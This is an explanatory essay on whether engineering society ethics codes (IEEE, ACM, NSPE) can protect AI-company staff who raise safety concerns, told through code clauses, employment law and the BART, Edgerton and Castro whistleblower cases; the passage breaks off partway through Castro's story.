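# Can engineering society ethics codes protect AI employees who raise safety concerns?

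## What the three codes ask of engineers, and what a society can do

A professional society is a voluntary membership body for an occupation. It runs conferences and journals, and most engineering societies also publish a code of ethics, which sets out how members should behave towards employers, colleagues and the public. The three American codes that matter most for people who build computer systems are those of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Under all three, engineers must put the public first and report dangers.

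Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that a new model has failed a safety test. She reports it, the company fires her, and she asks one of these societies for help. The society can investigate and publish an opinion on whether she acted properly. If she sues, it can send the court a written argument, and in principle it can give her money. It cannot make the company rehire her or hand over its records. The society is also not obliged to help her. IEEE's bylaws (2022) provide for this kind of support, but only as something the board of directors "may" offer.

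### Who joins

IEEE is by far the largest of the three societies. Its membership passed 500,000 for the first time in 2025 (IEEE, 2025). Members are individual engineers, scientists, teachers and students in more than 160 countries, and all agree to abide by the code when they join. According to IEEE's membership page, companies can subscribe to its publications but cannot join, vote or hold office.

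ACM is the equivalent body for computing. It had 103,009 members in its 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States, according to *New role*, a post by its secretary/treasurer (Crick, 2026). Every member commits to ethical conduct. ACM also addresses its code to a far wider group, including students and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way" (ACM, 2018), but the code is only advice for people who aren't members.

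NSPE is smaller and more selective, reporting more than 19,000 members in early 2026. To join, an American engineer needs either a Professional Engineer (PE) licence from a state board or the certificate that trainees earn on the way to one. NSPE may also admit engineers with foreign licences.

No law requires staff at AI labs to belong to any of these bodies before they train or test a model. Many staff could join IEEE or ACM, but fewer could join NSPE, since machine-learning researchers have little reason to hold an engineering licence.

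### What the codes require when something looks dangerous

The first duty in both the IEEE and NSPE codes is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". In ACM's code, the public good is "always the primary consideration". Schwartz (2017), NSPE's general counsel, points out in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics* that this is unusual, since lawyers owe their first duty to a client and doctors to a patient, while engineers owe theirs to the public. Schwartz accepts that this can put engineers in an "untenable position" with their employer.

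The codes differ more over what to do about a particular danger. IEEE members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The threshold is low, because the danger only has to be possible. But the clause doesn't specify whom to tell. Telling a line manager and telling a newspaper both count as disclosure, and the code gives no guidance on which to choose.

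NSPE's rule is narrower and firmer. When someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances "that endanger life or property", the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". This works well enough for a bridge, where a manager has rejected an engineer's calculation and the engineer can report it to a building department. The rule is harder to apply in an AI lab, where a researcher may have a worrying test result and an argument about what it means, but may not know of any agency responsible for handling such reports. Schwartz concedes that "appropriate authorities", a phrase found in many engineering codes, is too vague to tell an engineer where to go. But on Schwartz's account, an engineer who has reported to the appropriate authorities has met the duty, even if those authorities do nothing.

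The ACM code comes closest to describing the position of someone inside an AI company. It requires computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks" that could lead to harm. If their leaders then fail to reduce the risk, "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle. This wording permits whistleblowing but does not require it, and the code immediately adds that misguided reports can also do harm, so professionals should assess the situation carefully before reporting.

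A separate ACM clause specifically covers machine learning systems and calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing their risks. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. They must also report any issue that might result in major risk to "appropriate parties", a phrase no clearer than NSPE's. ACM adopted this text in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. The clause sets a demanding standard for a company that releases a large language model without knowing everything the model can do.

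The IEEE and ACM codes therefore give the engineer with the failed safety test good grounds to report it inside the company at once. NSPE's specific rule applies once a manager overrules her, and it requires her to tell an appropriate authority. At that point, ACM says that going further may be necessary, and IEEE lets her choose whom to tell.

### Where disclosure meets confidentiality

What she knows about the failed test is almost certainly her employer's confidential information, which she also has a duty to protect under two of the three codes.

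The NSPE code has two confidentiality clauses that do not quite match. The first forbids engineers to reveal facts or data without consent "except as authorized or required by law or this Code", which leaves room for a safety report. The second forbids them to disclose confidential information about an employer's "business affairs or technical processes" without consent, and it has no such exception. It also covers former employers, so it still applies to engineers who have been dismissed. Most readers would presumably let the first clause govern because public safety is paramount, but a company's lawyer could quote the second against an engineer who reports a safety concern.

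Under the ACM code, professionals should keep confidences unless the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's regulations or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities", after considering whether doing so is consistent with the code. This exception is broader than it looks, because releasing a system with unpredictable risks and no plan to reassess them arguably breaches the code, so evidence of it could be disclosed. But the exception restricts who can receive the evidence, and it is hard to see how a journalist could count as an appropriate authority.

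A more general clause in the ACM code allows professionals to break an employer's rule if they have "a compelling ethical justification". They should consider challenging the rule through existing channels first. Anyone who breaks the rule must "accept responsibility for that action", which leaves them to face the consequences.

The IEEE code has no clause on employers' secrets. Members agree to protect the privacy of others, to avoid unlawful conduct and not to injure anyone's reputation or employment through "false or malicious actions". An IEEE member therefore does not face the tension in NSPE's text, but she also cannot cite any sentence in the IEEE code to excuse breaking a promise of secrecy.

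Schwartz writes that an employer's restrictions "cannot stand in the way" of telling the appropriate people about a serious violation of law or a danger to the public. Schwartz also warns that engineers who breach a confidence generally violate their ethical duty, with some exceptions, and that their society may reprimand them. The two statements are compatible, but an engineer has to decide before disclosing which one applies to her case, and she may find out only afterwards whether her society agrees.

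### Discipline and ethical support

Discipline is action a society takes against a member for breaking its code. Ethical support is help for a person whose job is at risk because she followed it. According to an older IEEE ethics page, the board may act against members who infringe the code, and may assist members whom adherence to the code has placed "in jeopardy". Only support addresses a dismissed engineer's problem, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because IEEE gives both jobs to one committee. Neither the ACM code nor the NSPE code offers such support.

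A society can discipline its individual members but not an AI company, because it can only take away standing within the society, and a company has no membership. The penalties range from a letter of reprimand to expulsion, and in 2022 ACM's list also included bans from its conferences and publications. According to a note at the end of NSPE's code, only "real persons" can perform professional services, and real persons set the policies of businesses, so the form of a business does not excuse any engineer from following the code.

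In theory, a society could discipline the manager who dismissed the engineer, if the manager was a member. IEEE members agree to support colleagues and co-workers in following the code and "to not retaliate against individuals reporting a violation". The 1990 text on IEEE's older page has the promise of support but not the ban on retaliation, which IEEE added later. NSPE forbids members to injure another engineer's employment "maliciously or falsely", but malice or falsehood would be difficult to prove against a manager with a plausible business reason. ACM members should encourage and support adherence to the code by all computing professionals, including non-members.

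These are promises between individuals. IEEE's members agree to support their colleagues, but their agreement does not commit IEEE as an organisation to anything. If IEEE expelled a manager, that manager would still have their job and the power to dismiss people.

A complaint could also lead to discipline against the engineer who raised the alarm. An engineer who goes public with company data has arguably broken NSPE's second confidentiality clause, and the same code requires any NSPE member who knows of an alleged violation to report it to "appropriate professional bodies".

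IEEE runs a telephone and web line for reporting misconduct, but its published guidance rules out reports about members' employers. Members who want help with an employer "should seek their own counsel or consult their employers", though consulting an employer is little use to someone it has just dismissed.

A society that put indirect pressure on a company by telling members not to work there would risk violating antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade together. NSPE's code once prohibited competitive bidding for engineering work. A federal court ordered the ban's removal in litigation that reached the Supreme Court in 1978, and NSPE still prints a notice about it at the foot of the code. Refusing to work for a company differs from refusing to compete on price, but a cautious society's lawyers would probably raise the case.

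### The law around a dismissal

Employment in the United States is usually at will, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. To win, the engineer has to find a law or a contract that prohibits the company's reason for dismissing her. It is not enough to show that the dismissal was unfair, or even that the model failed its test.

Some statutes protect particular kinds of reports to particular recipients. Courts have added the public-policy exception, which makes it unlawful to dismiss someone for a reason that violates an established public policy. A standard example is dismissing a worker for refusing to lie under oath. States differ on how broadly the exception applies and which sources judges may use to identify the policy. A statute is the safest source. An engineering society's code is much less certain, and much of its practical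 value to a dismissed engineer depends on whether a court will accept it as a source of public policy.

Contracts can also work against her. Technology workers commonly sign a confidentiality agreement when they start, promising not to reveal the company's information. An employer may also ask departing workers to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company, in exchange for severance pay. This can silence even someone with no secrets to reveal, because a statement that is true and already public can still be disparaging. Whistleblower laws override such promises for some reports, but a code of ethics does not do so by itself. Schwartz holds that an employer's restrictions must give way to a public danger, but this is an ethical view that a judge enforcing a signed contract need not share.

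Licensing gives some engineers leverage that society membership does not. The state grants the licence, and certain work is illegal without it. Schwartz notes that a PE who seals plans outside her competence can lose her licence, on top of any discipline from her society. An engineer under pressure to sign can therefore tell her manager that signing would put her career at risk, and that the next licensed engineer would have the same worry. AI staff can rarely say this, because the industrial exemption in state rules lets engineers employed by companies work without a licence, and a researcher can spend a whole career training models without needing one.

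If the engineer sues, a society can file an amicus brief, a written argument from an organisation that is not a party to the case. In it, the society can tell the judges what the profession expects of its members and what other engineers are likely to conclude if the employer wins. The judges are free to ignore it. An engineer who settles early, or whose contract sends disputes to private arbitration, may never reach a court where a society could file a brief. Societies have rarely done this. IEEE's older ethics page, which lists awards as late as 2003, records only one IEEE amicus brief by then, filed in California in 1975 in the case of three engineers from Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the commuter railway around San Francisco.

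## The BART engineers, 1972–1975

In the 1960s BART set out to build a railway with computer-driven trains. It planned some 75 miles of track through three counties, with a top speed of 80 miles per hour. An automatic train control system would set each train's speed, stop it at the platforms and keep it a safe distance from the train ahead. According to Roberts in *BART History*, the attendant in the cab could stop the train in an emergency or take over at 25 miles per hour. The chronicle is credited to a local newspaper reporter and was signed in 1976 by BART's information office.

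BART hired a consortium of three firms, Parsons Brinckerhoff, Tudor and Bechtel, to design the railway and supervise its construction. The law required BART to accept the lowest bid, and in 1967 Westinghouse won the train control contract with a bid of about $26 million, $3 million below the next lowest. Hickman's *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART* (1994) found that nobody had tested Westinghouse's system before BART chose it. Neither BART nor the consortium had a group responsible for making sure that the trains, the trackside equipment and the central computers would work together.

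### Three engineers and a director

*Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* (Unger, 1973) is the fullest account of what followed. Stephen Unger was active in IEEE and later led the campaign there on the engineers' behalf. He worked from letters and more than 40 documents without interviewing anyone, and BART refused to give him its reasons, so his account leans towards the engineers' version.

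Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had worked in BART's maintenance section since 1966. BART sent him to spend ten months with the Westinghouse team that was developing the train control system, and he came away with serious doubts about it. From April 1969 he raised his concerns with his managers in five memos. In one he predicted that the finished system would have a failure serious enough to stop a train every three and a half hours on average.

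Max Blankenzee, a programmer who joined him in 1971, also wrote critical memos. His managers gave vague answers and warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in the construction section, watched contractors install and test the control and communications equipment. He thought that BART and the consortium were supervising this work unprofessionally and that the opening dates BART gave the public were unrealistic. His managers did not respond to his concerns either.

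In November 1971 the three took their concerns, in confidence, to Daniel Helix, one of BART's 12 directors, and gave him written material. They had gone over their managers' heads but not yet outside BART. Helix circulated a report to the other directors and top management, then took the matter to the press. Hjortsvang later told Gordon Friedlander, who covered the case for IEEE's magazine, *IEEE Spectrum*, that approaching Helix was a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention, and that he had felt at the time that publicity would be the worst thing that could happen to their proposals. Bruder was just as cautious, and some months before the dismissals he politely refused to talk to a reporter who had heard of trouble at BART.

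The board held a public meeting on 24 or 25 February 1972. Edward Burfine, a consulting engineer, presented the criticisms, and representatives of Westinghouse and the consortium replied. Unger could not establish whether Helix or the engineers had hired Burfine. The board backed management by ten votes to two, or by eight to two according to one of Unger's sources.

Management then looked for Helix's informants. The three engineers falsely denied that they were behind his intervention, and the denial later damaged their case. BART told them to resign or be fired, and when they refused to resign, it dismissed them immediately without written reasons. Unger dates the firings to 3 March 1972, while Hjortsvang told Friedlander they happened on 2 March. Hjortsvang said that the general manager, B. R. Stokes, fired them himself and accused them of disloyalty. BART ignored their requests for a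 hearing. Blankenzee later alleged that BART officials had also discouraged other employers from hiring him.

### The train at Fremont

The railway opened on 11 September 1972. Three weeks later, on 2 October, a two-car train was approaching Fremont, the last station on the line, when a crystal in its control electronics failed. The train received the wrong speed command and sped up when it should have slowed down. It ran past the platform and through a sand barrier. Nobody died, but the sources disagree about injuries. Unger writes that several passengers were hurt. Roberts writes that a few were bruised and none seriously injured, and a chronology filed with the same history lists no injuries.

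In *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, a later encyclopedia entry, Unger writes that the accident "decisively confirmed" the engineers' concerns. That is a little too strong, because the complaints he reports were about supervision, testing and how often the system would break down, and he does not record any of the engineers predicting this fault. Hickman reports that a 1971 hazard analysis had already identified the possibility that a train might receive too high a speed command, and that the consortium had not investigated further by the time this happened with passengers on board. This links the accident to the engineers' concerns better, because a systems engineering group of the kind Hjortsvang wanted would have had the job of following up such a warning.

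Several inquiries then supported the engineers in general terms. California's Legislative Analyst, A. A. Post, reported in November 1972 that BART had mismanaged parts of the project. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, found that simultaneous circuit failures could create unsafe conditions in the train-detection equipment. In *Bigger bugs in Bart?*, Friedlander concluded from these investigations that the control system needed redesigning before the whole railway could run safely. The state senate appointed three distinguished engineers to examine the system, and their January 1973 report was also critical. One of them, the former IEEE president Bernard Oliver, wrote to a Westinghouse vice-president that the design apparently "did not enjoy the attention of your top people".

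The federal accident investigators looked beyond the faulty crystal to how BART had organised safety. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* (1973) recommended that railways stop relying on "fail-safe" design, in which a broken part is supposed to leave the train in a safe state, and analyse hazards systematically instead. It also recommended that any new railway make someone responsible for safety from the earliest stage of planning.

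BART's general manager replied to Post's report in *Statement by B. R. Stokes, General Manager* (Stokes, 1972). He called it "deplorable" that some readers would infer that BART was unsafe, and wrote that nothing "could be further from the truth". The consortium complained that the investigators had interviewed outside critics without giving it a chance to respond. But in June 1972, three months after the dismissals, Stokes had told the directors in a memo about a serious fault in the train control. If a transmitter on one track failed, a signal could leak from the neighbouring track and cause a train that should have stopped to enter a section another train already occupied. Stokes expected Westinghouse to correct this quickly, and BART sent the memo to local newspapers. Management therefore did not hide every fault, and some of what it disclosed was at least as alarming as the warnings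 Unger attributes to the three engineers.

None of this got them their jobs back. Post's report acknowledged an engineering society's investigation as its starting point but did not mention the men whose warnings had led to that investigation.

### The California society investigates, then withdraws

That society was the California Society of Professional Engineers (CSPE), the state counterpart of NSPE. Bruder was a member and a licensed engineer. On 23 February 1972, just before the board meeting, he called CSPE's president, William Jones, and asked for support.

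Jones responded quickly. He and two members of the society's local Diablo chapter, Roy Anderson and Gilbert Verdugo, studied the engineers' claims and found them essentially correct. After the dismissals, Jones tried but failed to reach Stokes. He spoke to BART's chief engineer, who was surprised that the society took any interest. BART's top management declined to meet the society's representatives. Jones stated publicly that the three engineers had "acted in the best interest of the public welfare".

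CSPE had no power to make BART answer, so it turned to the state legislature, which did. On 19 June 1972 it sent the state senate a report by Anderson, *The BART Inquiry*, and the Diablo chapter organised a petition for a legislative investigation. This led to Post's inquiry into the railway but did less for the engineers. The petition made several specific charges against BART but left out the dismissals. CSPE took tentative steps towards a lawsuit on the engineers' behalf but never followed through.

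In November 1972 some of the society's officers accused the Diablo chapter of unethical conduct in its investigation. They relied on a provision in the code of ethics against criticising other engineers. Jones, who had started the investigation, was one of the accusers. Unger's encyclopedia entry does not explain why he changed sides. A committee heard the case and recommended rejecting the complaint. CSPE's board agreed and commended the chapter for its efforts to protect the public.

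The chapter won, but it had spent part of that autumn defending itself under the code it was trying to uphold. A rule against criticising colleagues is useful when engineers compete for clients by disparaging each other. But applied literally to a safety investigation, it would forbid almost any useful finding, because reporting a faulty part implies criticism of whoever designed it.

CSPE dropped the case towards the end of 1972. Unger writes that this was "apparently" because of pressure from members who worked for the consortium's firms, but he cites no document or witness. His explanation is plausible, since three of the largest engineering firms in the country must have employed some of the society's members, and those members had as much right as Bruder to say what the society should do.

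### The resolution of March 1974

The three engineers sued BART about a year after their dismissal, seeking $885,000. They alleged that BART had broken their contracts and violated their constitutional rights. They could bring the constitutional claim because BART was a public agency. Staff at a private AI company ordinarily could not, since the US Constitution restrains governments, not private employers.

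Unger published his account of the case in September 1973, in the newsletter of IEEE's Committee on Social Implications of Technology (CSIT). On 25 March 1974 the committee voted 16–0 to adopt a two-part resolution addressed to IEEE's board of directors. The text is in IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, written by members, including Unger, who were campaigning for IEEE to resume supporting dismissed engineers.

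In the first part, CSIT asked IEEE to set up permanent arrangements for supporting engineers whose ethical conduct had put them "in jeopardy". It suggested mediation, formal investigations with published findings, litigation and "the public condemnation of unfair employer practices". In the second part, CSIT asked IEEE to intervene in support of the BART engineers without waiting for those arrangements, and to help establish "an important precedent for the engineering profession".

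CSIT could not commit IEEE to any of this. Another IEEE committee, which dealt with ethics and employment, reviewed Unger's file and endorsed CSIT's position. The board's executive committee then appointed its own subcommittee, and IEEE eventually commissioned an amicus brief.

This was less than CSIT had asked for. The resolution called for intervention "in support of" the three engineers, but IEEE told its lawyers to set out general principles and not to side with them directly. IEEE therefore did not have to prove that the train control was unsafe or defend everything the engineers had done, and a judge might listen more readily to an organisation that was not vouching for one party. But because IEEE argued only from general principles, its legal argument did not rebut whatever BART might say about the men themselves.

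### What IEEE asked the court to decide

Frank and Jill Cummings drafted the brief, and IEEE filed it on 9 January 1975. They asked the court for two rulings.

One was that evidence of professional ethics was "relevant, material, and admissible". Lawyers can put evidence before a jury only if it bears on a question in the case. BART could have objected that it had hired the engineers under an ordinary employment contract and that a private society's code was irrelevant to it. If the judge had agreed, the jury might never have heard that engineers are supposed to put the public first. Admitting the evidence would have let the jury consider it, but would not by itself have made the dismissals unlawful.

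The other ruling dealt with the law that the judge and jury should apply. The lawyers argued that because engineers have an obligation to protect public safety, every engineer's employment contract contains an implied term that the engineer will do so. They concluded that an employer who dismisses an engineer for acting to protect the public breaks the contract.

An implied term is one that a court reads into a contract although neither side wrote it down, sometimes because both sides must have meant it. IEEE's lawyers wanted this term implied "as a matter of law", which would have put it into engineers' contracts whatever their employers had intended. The three engineers would not have needed to show that BART had agreed to it.

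Which society an engineer belonged to should not have mattered much either. IEEE adopted its modern code only in 1974, two years after the dismissals. When Unger defended the engineers' conduct in 1973, he judged it by NSPE's code.

The step from the implied term to a breach by BART is the weakest part of the argument. As the lawyers worded it, the term is a promise by the engineer, and normally only the person who makes a promise can break it. To hold BART liable, the court would have had to find a matching promise by BART not to punish the engineer for doing what the contract required. There is a good case for finding one, because it would be odd for a contract to require something of an employee and also let the employer dismiss her for doing it. But BART could have replied that it had never asked for this duty, and that the court would be taking away an employer's usual freedom to dismiss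 at will.

The lawyers also had to say how large a part safety must have played in the dismissal. The version in *IEEE Spectrum* has an error that makes the sentence meaningless, but they evidently meant a dismissal "solely or in substantial part" because the engineer had acted to protect the public. At trial, BART could have said that it fired the three for lying to management about Helix. Under the "substantial part" test, the engineers could still have won if their safety warnings were also a substantial reason.

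If BART had asked the judge to end the case without a full trial, arguing that it could dismiss staff for any reason, the ruling would have rebutted that argument. If the case had gone to a jury, the judge would have told the jurors that the duty and the implied term existed. The jurors would then have decided why BART dismissed the engineers and whether the engineers had really been acting to protect the public.

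IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers* describes the brief as an argument from the public-policy exception, but IEEE asked for rulings on breach of contract, a related but different idea. The difference affects what a dismissed engineer can recover. Contract damages generally compensate for losses such as wages. Some later courts let dismissed employees sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, where a jury may add punitive damages. The judge in the BART case never ruled on the society's code, so how those later courts treated such codes is a separate matter.

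### The settlement

Shortly after IEEE filed the brief, BART offered to settle and the three engineers accepted. Unger gives the sum as a "reported" $75,000. His wording suggests that this was the total for all three, about 8 per cent of what they had sought, or $25,000 each if they shared it equally. *BART開発問題と IEEE* ("The BART development problem and IEEE"), a teaching case from the Japanese engineering institute IEICE, gives the figure as $75,000 each, or $225,000 in all. Unger is the better authority because he followed the case from 1973. The Japanese text lists his book among its references, so its figure may be a misreading of his.

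The engineers settled because they were short of money and unsure of winning. Their false denials to management added to the uncertainty, since BART could have used them to attack the men's honesty and to give another reason for the dismissals. Unger does not mention any financial help to the engineers from IEEE or CSPE. IEEE had paid for a legal argument meant to help them, but the court never ruled on it because they settled.

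A court sets a precedent by deciding a point of law, and a settlement ends the case before that happens. IEEE had no power to keep the case going. Going to trial would not have guaranteed a precedent. The engineers could have lost, or won on narrower grounds, and a victory before a trial judge would not have bound other courts. For a binding precedent, an appeal court would have had to adopt IEEE's argument in a published decision. The settlement deprived the profession of a chance at a precedent, though perhaps not a very large chance.

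The lawsuit had been going for well over a year when IEEE filed its brief, and BART made the engineers an offer soon afterward. Unger reports this sequence but doesn't claim that the brief caused the offer. He explains why the engineers accepted the money but doesn't give BART's reasons for offering it.

BART had other reasons to settle by then. Stokes, who had dismissed the engineers, left at the end of June 1974. On 18 November BART sued the consortium, Westinghouse and other suppliers for more than $200 million, alleging faulty design and manufacture. BART would then have found it awkward to tell another court that the engineers had been wrong to criticise the train control, because Westinghouse's lawyers could have quoted this against it. On 2 December the first elected board took office, replacing the appointed board that had voted down Helix's criticisms. The new directors had no obvious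 reason to defend that vote, and BART was short of money. In January 1975, the month of the brief, a train without passengers collided with a maintenance vehicle in a fatal accident. Hickman reports that the accident was blamed on the train detection system, which could not detect such vehicles.

The brief may still have helped by showing BART that it could lose on a principle that would affect every engineer it employed, and that a large professional body cared about the result. Or it may have hastened an offer that BART would have made anyway. Unger cites no minutes or letters from the settlement talks, which might show which happened, and the order of events alone is not enough to credit IEEE with the result.

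Unger writes that the engineers needed one to two years to rebuild their careers and that the effect on their personal lives was painful. Looking back, they felt that they could not have justified doing anything else. In 1978, the year IEEE created a procedure for supporting members in their position, CSIT gave the three its first Award for Outstanding Service in the Public Interest. Each received a certificate and $750.

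## Virginia Edgerton, Salvador Castro and the end of IEEE support, 1977–2005

When IEEE filed its brief in the BART case, it had no standing procedure for helping an engineer in trouble or for disciplining a member who broke its code. It began writing them in 1977. According to the campaigners' timeline in IEEE Spectrum, members of the board of directors wanted only a disciplinary procedure. The United States Activities Board (USAB), the part of IEEE that looked after American members' careers, also wanted one for supporting engineers.

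The timeline doesn't include the directors' reasons, and Unger and his allies don't give them elsewhere. One possible reason is that discipline involves only IEEE and someone who has agreed to its code, while support means judging an employer who hasn't agreed to it and whose managers may well be IEEE members too. Another is that such work was new to IEEE, whose constitution had limited it to technical activities until 1972, when members voted by more than four to one to add professional ones.

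One Saturday in the spring of 1977, a USAB task force met in a New York hotel and sketched both procedures. Unger led the work on discipline. Walter Elden, a communications engineer, led the work on support and describes the meeting in his memoir, *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki. Elden presented the drafts to the board, and IEEE merged them with a version that Jim Fairman, an engineer and lawyer, had written independently. In February 1978, the board set up the Member Conduct Committee with Fairman as its first chair.

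A compromise between the two boards gave the committee the power both to start disciplinary proceedings and to investigate requests for support. The combination was awkward from the start, because the committee had to stay impartial when hearing complaints but would eventually have to take somebody's side when helping people.

Unger and Elden are the main sources for the next forty years of this history. They took part in many of the events and lost most of the arguments. By 2017 IEEE had not published its own account.

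### Edgerton and the police computer

New York's police had dispatched patrol cars by computer since the mid-1970s. A dispatcher typed in the address of an emergency, and within seconds the system, called SPRINT, displayed the location of the nearest car. In 1977 a committee of senior city officials was preparing a second system, PROMIS, which would give prosecutors information about their cases, such as witnesses' addresses and hearing dates. The Manhattan district attorney chaired the committee, and the police commissioner sat on it. Its only computer experts were the project director and Virginia Edgerton, an experienced systems analyst who had joined early that year to work under him.

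That spring Edgerton learned that PROMIS would run on the same computer as SPRINT. According to Unger's *Virginia Edgerton*, she worried that the extra work would slow the computer's responses to police dispatchers, and she found no sign that anyone had studied the problem. Her supervisor disagreed, gave no technical reason and told her to drop it. She asked IEEE for advice, then wrote a memorandum calling for a study. Her supervisor rejected it out of hand, so she sent copies of a memorandum to the committee members with a covering letter. The project director immediately dismissed her for disobeying his orders by writing to them. He also said that the police department's computer staff were already discussing the issue.

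Edgerton's case was more clear-cut than BART. She wrote openly to the officials in charge of her project, and Unger doesn't report that she went to the press or made any false denial that the city could have used against her.

CSIT, the IEEE committee that had taken up the BART case, investigated first. Unger chaired the three-member inquiry. CSIT's consultant talked to Edgerton and said that such questions were hard to answer and that a study seemed reasonable. Her supervisor and another city official both said that the matter was under study, but they cited no reports and named nobody doing the work. Edgerton said that the police department had no analysts qualified to do it, and city officials did not contradict her when given the chance.

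The investigators asked whether a manager should overrule a qualified professional on a question of public safety without giving reasons or hearing her out. They concluded that the IEEE code fully justified what Edgerton had done and that her employer had no justification for its treatment of her. They did not have to decide whether PROMIS would have slowed the dispatching system, which Edgerton herself did not claim to know. Their question was a sensible one for a professional society, because IEEE could find out whether anyone had answered Edgerton but had no access to the city's computer and could not have settled the technical argument.

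CSIT took its report to IEEE's executive committee, which passed the case to the new Member Conduct Committee. That committee reviewed CSIT's work and reached similar conclusions. Both findings therefore rested largely on CSIT's investigation, which was led by the man who had campaigned for the BART engineers.

The campaigners' timeline dates IEEE's approval of support for Edgerton to 1979, but a later post from the same group, IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, gives 1978, although Elden edited both. The 1978 date is almost certainly right. Unger wrote in 1999 that IEEE's leaders had not approved a recommendation for support "since the 1978 Edgerton case", and a reading list in Elden's *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* (2015) cites a 1978 issue of CSIT's newsletter for an account of the case. CSIT gave Edgerton its public-interest award in 1979, which may explain the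 later date.

IEEE supported Edgerton by issuing its findings and, after CSIT pressed for it, allowing them to be published. CSIT's newsletter was the only IEEE periodical that printed the reports in full. The Member Conduct Committee did not follow up the case. The city gave Edgerton no way to appeal, and she started a small company selling data processing services. Neither Unger nor Elden mentions a lawsuit, any money from IEEE or an offer of her old job, so IEEE seems to have vindicated her without changing her situation.

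Edgerton's memorandum may have helped the public more than it helped her. The city never put PROMIS on the computer that ran SPRINT. Unger thinks the memorandum may have prevented serious harm, but concedes that nobody can establish why the city changed its plans.

### Eighteen quiet years

In the 18 years after the Edgerton case, the Member Conduct Committee did very little. By Unger's count, it used its disciplinary power once. It recommended support for one other engineer, but the executive committee refused. Unger adds, in a passage reproduced in Elden's memoir on ETHW, that the committee gave help of any kind in only a handful of other cases.

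Elden himself brought one of the unsuccessful complaints. He had worked for the aerospace company Martin Marietta, where he organised meetings and wrote papers on ethics, licensing and engineers' pay. His director of engineering called him an extremist. In August 1974 the company told him to resign or be dismissed, officially for missing schedules. The director was a senior member of IEEE and a licensed engineer, so when the Member Conduct Committee began work, Elden charged him with breaking the code. The committee declined to proceed. Elden gives only his own side, and the events were several years old and did not involve a dangerous product. But his is the only case in these accounts in which an engineer asked IEEE to discipline the manager who had forced him out.

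Unger blames the lack of cases on an almost complete lack of publicity, and the committee seems to have agreed. By Elden's count, ten of its annual reports and all four five-yearly reviews of its work included calls for IEEE to tell members the committee existed. An engineer in Edgerton's position during the 1980s would probably not have known she could ask IEEE for support.

In the early 1990s USAB's ethics committee proposed that IEEE send every member a copy of the code, publish regular articles on ethics, run an advice hotline and create a fund for engineers in trouble. The board studied the plan for two years and endorsed it in November 1994. In 1995 it set up an IEEE-wide ethics committee to carry out the plan. Unger joined this committee and chaired it in 1997 and 1998.

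### The hotline

The hotline opened in August 1996. IEEE staff answered routine questions and sent the rest to volunteers on the ethics committee, who usually replied within a few days, mostly by e-mail. Inquiries from outside the United States generally went to committee members from those regions. The volunteers gave no legal advice and did not speak for IEEE. The hotline received only one or two contacts a week. IEEE then had more than 330,000 members, and Unger had the impression that very few of them had heard of the service.

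Some callers complained that reviewers had misused their papers or that colleagues had failed to credit their work. Others had found something illegal or dangerous. A software engineer discovered that his company was building products on other firms' programs without licences. An engineer who tested chip wafers from a supplier had orders to falsify the results so that the company could cheat the supplier. At a hospital, a group writing software for an intensive-care monitoring system had fallen so far behind that it planned to reduce testing. An official dismissed an engineer who insisted on putting legally required emergency exit lights in a university building.

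These accounts come from the callers. Unger (1999), in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases*, was fairly confident of the essentials but warned that nobody had carefully investigated most of the cases, and that he didn't know how most had ended. He says the hotline's suggestions led to satisfactory results in several situations. In others, volunteers told callers that they appeared to have been badly treated but would find it very hard to make a case, and would probably do better to look for another job.

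The hotline volunteers suggested that two callers apply to the Member Conduct Committee. The committee recommended supporting both, and IEEE's leaders agreed. Only one engineer had won that kind of support in the 18 years before the hotline helped these two get it within about a year. Unger doesn't name them, but one was evidently Salvador Castro.

### Castro and the infant respirator

Castro was a senior engineer at Air-Shields, a hospital equipment maker in Hatboro, Pennsylvania. He had degrees in electrical and mechanical engineering and held engineering licences in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Unger writes in *Salvador Castro* that in late 1995 a colleague asked Castro to check an infant respirator the company sold. Its relief valve was in the wrong place, so the pressure in a baby's lungs could rise to a dangerous level in some circumstances. Moving the valve closer to the baby would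 have been an easy fix. Several hundred of the machines were already in use.

Castro told a manager about the defect and assumed the company would deal with it, as it had dealt with such problems when he worked there years earlier. Some months later he found that nothing had changed. He said he would report the defect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, if the company did nothing. The company fired him shortly afterwards, in March 1996, for supposedly failing to meet the requirements of his job. He later learned that a hospital doctor had also noticed the defect and that the FDA was already involved, though apparently to little effect.

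Castro hired a lawyer and sued, mainly to get the Pennsylvania courts to recognise a public-policy exception that would cover engineers like him. No statute fitted his case. Kumagai (2004), in *The Whistle-Blower's Dilemma*, an article for IEEE's magazine, points out that federal water pollution law made it illegal to fire whistle-blowers, but no such rule protected people who reported problems to the FDA.

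Castro reached IEEE through the hotline, which opened five months after his dismissal. Unger asked Mal Benjamin, an engineer with long biomedical experience, to assess Castro and his claims. Benjamin met Castro and reported that he seemed an able engineer and was clearly right about the valve. Unger then met Castro several times and suggested that he apply to the Member Conduct Committee.

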